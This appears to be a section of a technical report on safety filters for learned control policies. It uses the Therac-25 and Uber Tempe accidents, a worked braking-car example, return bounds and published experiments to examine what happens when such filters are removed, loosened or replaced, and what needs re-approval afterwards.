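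The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented dangerous settings. The Therac-25 relied more on software for this protection. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Years of use with the interlocks were therefore no evidence that the software was safe without them. When the manufacturer could not reproduce the reported Therac-25 accidents, it assumed a hardware fault, made minor changes and announced that safety had improved by several orders of magnitude.

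The Therac case is the closest historical parallel to removing a filter because the system had a good record with the filter in place. The main difference is that the Therac software did not learn. The interlocks hid an error that was already there, whereas a policy can acquire unsafe behaviour because a filter makes it harmless during training. A learned policy with a clean filtered record therefore deserves more suspicion than the Therac software did.

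The Therac-25 also differs from a learned policy in its type of error. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as omissions and environmental conditions that the designers mishandled. A policy that has never encountered the states its filter keeps it from reaching has this more common kind of gap, with no faulty line of code for an engineer to find.

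Replacing the hardware with more software does not necessarily restore the protection. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. The same risk arises when a filter shares a computer with the policy.

### Uber's test car: emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's automated driving system. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

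The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two technical reasons for the deactivation. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, an early account of the investigation, cites Uber's wish to reduce erratic behaviour. This is consistent with the final report's finding that Uber's own system delayed emergency braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms.

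Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time the classification changed. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then suppressed braking for a second. It was also designed not to brake fully when braking could only make a collision less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

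Volvo later simulated what its own braking would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This was a silent-observer check done after the accident, and its assumption of ideal sensors favoured Volvo's system. Running that system silently on the road might not have worked, because its radar could have interfered with Uber's even without any control of the brakes.

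Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved such a collision, the 3/n rule would allow a rate as high as 6 per 100,000 trips. The actual evidence was weaker, because operators could take over and few of the trips may have included someone crossing between intersections at night.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. Uber later made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, so the conflict between them and Uber's own system could be resolved.

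Uber's system always drove with Volvo's braking off, so the crash is not an example of dependence. It supports the more limited conclusion, about learned policies, that a separate filter can catch errors the main controller's own emergency logic misses, and that a developer who disables the filter needs an equally capable replacement. Uber's replacement was a human operator, the same safeguard a developer might choose for a silent-observer trial. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving that evening looking down towards where she had put her phone.

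## What happens when the filter is loosened or replaced?

Removing a filter is the extreme case of loosening it. More often, developers change the filter and keep it running. They make it intervene later because it raises too many false alarms or earlier because the brakes have worn, or they replace a Simplex switch with a barrier filter. The policy then runs with a filter it did not train with.

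Whether the machine stays safe after the filter changes is separate from whether it still does its task well. A filter is valid if its proof holds for the real machine. If the new filter is valid and the machine is in that filter's safe set when the change takes effect, the machine stays safe whatever the policy proposes and whichever filter it trained with. This is the same argument used to certify a permanent filter.

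Performance depends on the policy and the filter together. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a policy that runs through the filter it trained with, but not to the same policy behind another filter. Wu and colleagues consider it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections by that filter.

### The braking car behind new filters

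The car from the earlier example starts 20 metres from a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Policy A always commands full speed, and policy B brakes fully once the car is 10 metres from the wall. With the original switch, which brakes at the stopping distance, the car comes within 1 metre of the wall in 2.4 seconds under either policy.

Suppose the developer loosens the filter by resetting its switch for brakes that decelerate the car at 8 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from top speed is then 10²/(2 × 8), so the switch acts at 6.25 metres. If the car has such brakes, the filter is valid and policy A reaches the 1-metre mark in 2.1 seconds. If the brakes still decelerate the car at only 5 metres per second squared, A hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 6.25), or 6.1 metres per second. Policy B brakes at 10 metres on its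 own and stops in time.

A tighter switch, set for braking of 4 m/s², acts 12.5 metres from the wall and limits speed to about √(8d) metres per second at distance d. Policy A now needs 2.5 seconds. Policy B reaches the 10-metre point at 8.9 metres per second instead of 10, brakes as hard as before, and stops 2 metres from the wall, so it never reaches the 1-metre mark.

A barrier filter could instead use the distance to the wall as its function h and let h shrink by at most half its value per second, so the car's speed in metres per second could never exceed half its distance in metres. With this filter, policy A's distance follows 20e^(−t/2), so the car takes 2 ln 20, or 6.0 seconds, to come within 1 metre of the wall. Policy B reaches the 10-metre point at only 5 metres per second, brakes fully, and stops 7.5 metres from the wall.

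| Filter | Actual brakes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original switch, assumes 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Looser switch, assumes 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 2.1 s | Halts 3.75 m from the wall |
| Looser switch, assumes 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | Hits the wall at 6.1 m/s | 2.4 s |
| Tighter switch, assumes 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 2.5 s | Halts 2 m from the wall |
| Barrier filter on speed | 5 m/s² | 6.0 s | Halts 7.5 m from the wall |

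Policy B would be the better choice if the developer wanted to remove the filter, but it copes badly with most of these changes. In training, the car always reached the 10-metre point at top speed, so B had no reason to learn to check its speed there. Policy A depends completely on the filter, and for that reason it goes as fast as any valid filter allows. A policy that is safe without its filter may therefore still perform poorly behind a different one. (In the second row, B's trouble comes from the new brakes, and it would halt at the same point with no filter at all.)

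### Changing the filter while the machine is moving

A valid filter can also be installed too late. Suppose the car's worn brakes can now slow it by only 4 metres per second squared, and the developer installs the correct, tighter switch when the car is 11 metres from the wall at top speed. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it is already outside the new safe set. The switch brakes at once, but the car still hits the wall at 3.5 metres per second. The old switch would have waited until 10 metres, and the car would have hit the wall at 4.5 metres per second.

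If a barrier filter starts outside its safe set, there may be no available action that meets its condition. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used for robots with controlled acceleration can violate the condition for a penalty in the optimisation, so it always produces an action, but an action that violates the condition has no safety guarantee. Changing filters when the machine is at rest, or in some other state in the new safe set, avoids this problem.

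When a filter is loosened, the machine is already inside the larger set, but someone has to prove that the added states are safe. The adaptive switch of Maderbacher and colleagues produces such proofs during operation. In their example of two connected water tanks, the level must stay below 0.8 metres and the right-hand tank must refill in time when it runs low. The first proof covers only the levels that the fallback controller reaches from a narrow range of starting levels. Each time the advanced controller tries to leave the proven region and the proof for the new state succeeds, the region expands to include that state and all the states the fallback controller could reach from it.

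Maderbacher and colleagues ran this switch for 500 control cycles with each of three simple controllers: one added no water, one added a constant flow and one added random amounts. The proven region grew into a different shape each time, because the system only examines states that the current controller's proposed actions would lead to. A new controller could safely use a region grown for an old one, but at first it might trigger many proof attempts, and interventions when those attempts fail.

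### How much return can a change of filter cost?

If the policy stays the same, the effect on performance has a simple bound. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R, and let γ be the discount factor. Suppose the two filters would execute different actions with probability at most δ at every step up to their first disagreement.

1. Imagine two copies of the machine, one behind each filter, with the same starting state and the same random disturbances. Until the filters first disagree, both copies receive the same actions, pass through the same states and earn the same rewards.
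2. In the worst case the chance of disagreement is δ at every step. The first disagreement then comes after exactly t steps of agreement with probability (1 − δ)ᵗδ.
3. From that step on, one copy might earn R every time and the other nothing. Seen from the start of the episode, this difference is worth at most γᵗR/(1 − γ).
4. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives

difference in return ≤ Rδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

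The highest possible return is R/(1 − γ), so the bound as a share of that maximum is δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). With γ = 0.99, it comes to:

| Chance of disagreement per step, δ | Largest possible change, as a share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Two filters that agree on 99% of steps can lead to very different returns. A discount factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to about the next hundred steps, and the filters are likely to disagree at least once in that span.

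The bound is pessimistic when the filters' actions differ only slightly, or when the machine soon recovers from the difference. It is realistic for policy B with the barrier filter, where the new filter changes the approach speed and the car then stands still for the rest of the episode. The bound does not measure safety, because it treats a crash as no worse than receiving no reward.

A developer can measure the disagreement between the old and new filters before making the change. The old filter stays in control while the new one runs alongside it without affecting the actions, and the developer records the first step T in each episode at which their outputs differ. The developer then averages γᵀ over all episodes, counting episodes without a disagreement as zero, and uses this average in place of the share in the table. With γ = 0.99, if the first disagreement never came before step 300,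 the return could change by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the maximum.

For removal, the "new filter" passes every action, so δ is simply the chance of an intervention. Gadipudi and colleagues derive a bound on safety for this case, for robots whose velocity the policy sets directly. At each step, the probability of a collision with a given obstacle is at most

C × (average of ν² over the training states) / (αρ)².

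Here ν is the amount by which the policy's action violates the barrier condition, α is the filter's constant and ρ is the safety margin. C is an upper limit on the ratio between how often the robots visit any group of states in operation and how often training sampled it. If αρ is 0.225 metres per second and the root-mean-square value of ν is 0.01, the bound is 0.2% when C is 1 and 2% when C is 10. Removing the filter changes where the robots go, so it can raise C even if the policy stays the same.

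### Experiments that train behind one filter and test behind another

Few experiments make this comparison, and the clearest results come from studies of other questions. One result, on tightening the filter, comes from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trained neural networks to play a two-player version of Snake. Each snake tries to eat its own apples first or to cut off its opponent. At every crossing, a filter calculates the lowest achievable risk of a collision for each corridor and blocks any whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every corridor exceeds it, the filter allows only the safest.

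One policy trained with a loose threshold of 0.5 and others with a strict threshold of 0.01. Each then played 1,000 games with the strict filter and 1,000 with none:

| Training | Wins, strict filter | Wins, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 913 | 870 |
| Strict filter | 906 | 698 |
| Strict filter, penalty for blocked actions | 919 | 776 |
| Loose filter, penalty for blocked actions | 925 | 741 |

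Tightening the filter after training did no visible harm. The policy trained with the loose filter won 6 more games than the comparable policy trained with the strict one, a difference with a standard error of about 12 games. No policy lost through a collision while the strict filter was on, so that filter protected even a policy that had never trained with it. But this game is a weak test of performance, because even the policy trained without any filter did about as well as the rest. If training without a filter doesn't reduce wins, training with a different filter is unlikely to reduce them much. Policies that had trained with a filter won between 143 and 208 fewer games when it was removed.

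The filter of Zhang and colleagues has two learned parts, a critic that judges how safe an action is and a network that corrects unsafe actions. They kept the policy and the critic but replaced the network with a search, which tries 1,025 random actions and executes the one closest to the proposed action among those the critic accepts. For the object on a line, the results did not change. In the circle-driving task, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 96.9%, and the return fell from 19.2 to 18.8, which is within the variation between training runs. The search also took 18 times as long as the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is the better filter, but the search may also have done worse because the policy had adapted to the network's corrections. Deciding between these explanations would require training a policy with the search.

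For policies that learned from demonstrations without a filter, the type of filter added later can greatly affect task success. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* compared a filter that keeps the robot on the path its policy planned with filters that push it away from danger, including barrier filters. The path-keeping filter improved task success by up to 68%, which the paper attributes to the robot staying in situations like those in the demonstrations.

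Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed their filter between training and testing. In training it minimised only the correction to the next action. In testing it minimised the corrections to the next two, because this reduced chatter in every policy they tried and added little computation. For the real drone, they also refitted the filter's model, which made the filter more cautious. Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% on the real drone, compared with about 7% in simulation, and they suggest that the extra caution explains the larger gain. If so, training with one filter helps a policy perform under a stricter version of it. They do not report results for the unchanged filter, so we don't know how the change affected performance.

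A proper experiment would train policies behind each of several filters and test every policy behind all of them. The filters could be, for example, a loose switch, a tight switch and a barrier filter, all proven valid for the same machine. Comparing policies that trained with different filters but run behind the same one would separate the effect of an unfamiliar filter from the filter's own effect on performance. The results of Hamilton and colleagues varied so much by chance that each group would need at least ten training runs, and probably more. Much of the training has already been done. Hamilton and colleagues trained policies behind four filters on the same docking task, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to cross a slippery grid beside lava with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. If those trained networks were available, only the cross-tests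 would still need to be run.

### Retraining and training across filters

The most direct remedy is to retrain the policy in the new filtered environment. If the new filter is perfect, the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to the retrained policy and new filter. The two-stage method of Wu and colleagues suits retraining well because it finishes the filter before training the game policy, so a developer with a new filter repeats only the second stage. The distillation method of Gadipudi and colleagues might take even less work, because the developer could run the new filter on the method's artificial near-collision states without moving a robot.

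Some training methods already change the filter as the policy learns. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a small racing car learns on a real track, and a monitor ends the attempt when the car points too far away from the reference line. The permitted angle grows by a fixed amount after each completed lap and shrinks by the same amount after each track violation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) widens the region in which the policy keeps control at a constant rate throughout training. On a simulated four-legged robot, the policy earned more reward with this schedule than with a fixed region or two other ways of widening it. Both methods loosen the filter gradually as a curriculum, so that early mistakes stay small. The policy trains under many filter settings this way, but it adapts to the loosest one last and may lose its ability to work with a strict one.

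A developer who expects repeated changes could instead draw a filter at random for each training episode. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does something similar. Its filters contain quantities that the machine estimates while it runs, such as the slope of a railway track, and some of its agents train across many settings. In a task where a robot with a lamp crosses a bridge at night, the best hand-written estimation rule differed between two settings, and a learned rule matched the best one in each.

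Training a policy with a range of filters does not make it safe without one, and may make it less safe. In the car example, policy A is as fast as the filter permits under every valid filter, while policy B sometimes stops before the 1-metre mark and keeps losing reward. Training with random filters would therefore favour A, which hits the wall when the filter is removed.

### Giving the policy the filter's settings

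A policy can respond more precisely to a change in the filter if it receives the filter's settings as an input. For the car, the setting is the braking strength b that the switch assumes. A third policy, C, could drive at full speed until the distance to the wall falls to v²/(2b) and then brake just hard enough to stay at that limit. It would be as fast as A behind each of the three switches and would hardly ever trigger them, so it would score better than A if training penalised interventions. Training has to vary b, however, because a network won't learn to use an input that never changes.

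Gadipudi and colleagues similarly include the value of the filter's barrier function in the policy's input for each nearby obstacle or robot. This value already contains the safety margin, so if the developer widened the margin, the value would change as if every obstacle were closer. They trained with a single filter, so they have not tested whether the policy would react correctly to such a change.

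*AnySafe* (2025) passes the setting to the filter instead. Its learned filter works on a compressed representation of the robot's observations and takes the situation to avoid as an input, so the user can change the constraint during operation. It was about as safe as a filter trained for one fixed constraint. The developer doesn't have to build a new filter for every constraint, but the policy being filtered must still work under each new one.

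Sharing settings with the filter helps policy C work with it, but it also means that C, unlike B, has the same errors as the filter. If the switch's braking value is wrongly set to 8, C uses that value too, and neither brakes until the car is 6.25 metres from the wall. The car then crashes at 6.1 metres per second, the same speed as with policy A.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a takeover

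In the original Simplex designs, one unsafe command disabled the advanced controller until somebody switched it on again by hand. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the time after a takeover to correct the policy:

1. The policy proposes an action from which the fallback controller might not be able to recover. The switch rejects it and gives control to the fallback controller.
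2. The policy continues to propose actions, which no longer reach the machine. A simulator calculates where each one would have led.
3. The learning algorithm penalises a proposal heavily if it would have triggered the switch, gives it the ordinary task reward otherwise, and updates the policy.
4. The policy regains control when a further takeover is unlikely, for example when a simulation of the next few steps with the updated policy triggers none.

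The switch keeps checking every action, so returning control to the learned policy too early can reduce performance but not safety. The algorithm learns from the policy's own proposals rather than the fallback controller's actions. On a pendulum, Phan and colleagues found that policies trained on the fallback controller's actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained on their own penalised proposals never did.

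Phan and colleagues tried the full design on a simulated rover that drives to a target between 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates. They then tested the policy before and after retraining from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training achieved less than these updates, which they explain by saying that retraining concentrates on states the machine actually visits. They also tested an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Its runs with an unrecoverable proposal fell from 1,000 to zero, but they had deliberately left its first policy undertrained.

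Both tests kept the filter fixed. If the filter were tightened, the method should work well, because takeovers would occur in exactly the states where the new filter is stricter, and each would produce training data there. If the filter were loosened, takeovers would become rarer, and the policy learns only during takeovers. A cautious policy that never triggered the old filter would not trigger the looser one either, so it would never learn to use the additional freedom.

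### What needs new approval after a change

If the policy changes but a proven filter does not, the safety proof still holds, so Neural Simplex can update a policy in operation. Engineers still have to repeat the performance tests and count the new policy's unsafe proposals, because the filter could fail on any of them.

A learned filter has no such proof, so a new policy also requires new safety tests. Zhang and colleagues froze their finished filter and trained a new policy behind it from scratch. In the circle-driving task, all test episodes were safe, as before, and the return was 18.5 instead of 19.2. Other learned filters may not transfer as well, as Wu and colleagues found in their robot games.

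The proof needed after a filter change depends on the kind of change. A Simplex switch that acts earlier may need little new work. If engineers have proved that the fallback controller can stop the car from every state with v²/10 ≤ d, a switch that brakes sooner hands over inside that region, where the proof already applies. A switch that acts later needs a proof for every added state. Maderbacher and colleagues automate this proof, but approval then has to cover the proof software too, since an error in it could admit a dangerous state.

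Even tightening a barrier filter requires a new check, because the machine may not be able to stay within the smaller set of states. In the car example, following the speed cap requires a deceleration, in metres per second squared, equal to a quarter of the distance to the wall in metres. At 20 metres this is 5, the most the brakes can deliver. A car with a top speed of 15 metres per second would first meet the cap at 30 metres, where it would need 7.5. The filter would have no permitted action there, although the car could still stop in time.

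| Change | Safety proof | Tests of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, same proven filter | Still holds | Repeat |
| Switch acts earlier, same fallback controller | Holds if the fallback's proof covers the old region | Repeat |
| Switch acts later | New proof for the added states | Repeat |
| New barrier function, model or design | New proof | Repeat |
| Filter removed | Proof of the policy itself | Repeat without the filter |

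The last column applies even if the policy is unchanged. A new filter leads the machine through different states, so old records of returns and unsafe proposals no longer describe its behavior. A developer who plans to change both parts should therefore approve the new filter before retraining the policy with it in place. Otherwise, the developer would have to restart the policy's tests once the new filter was installed.
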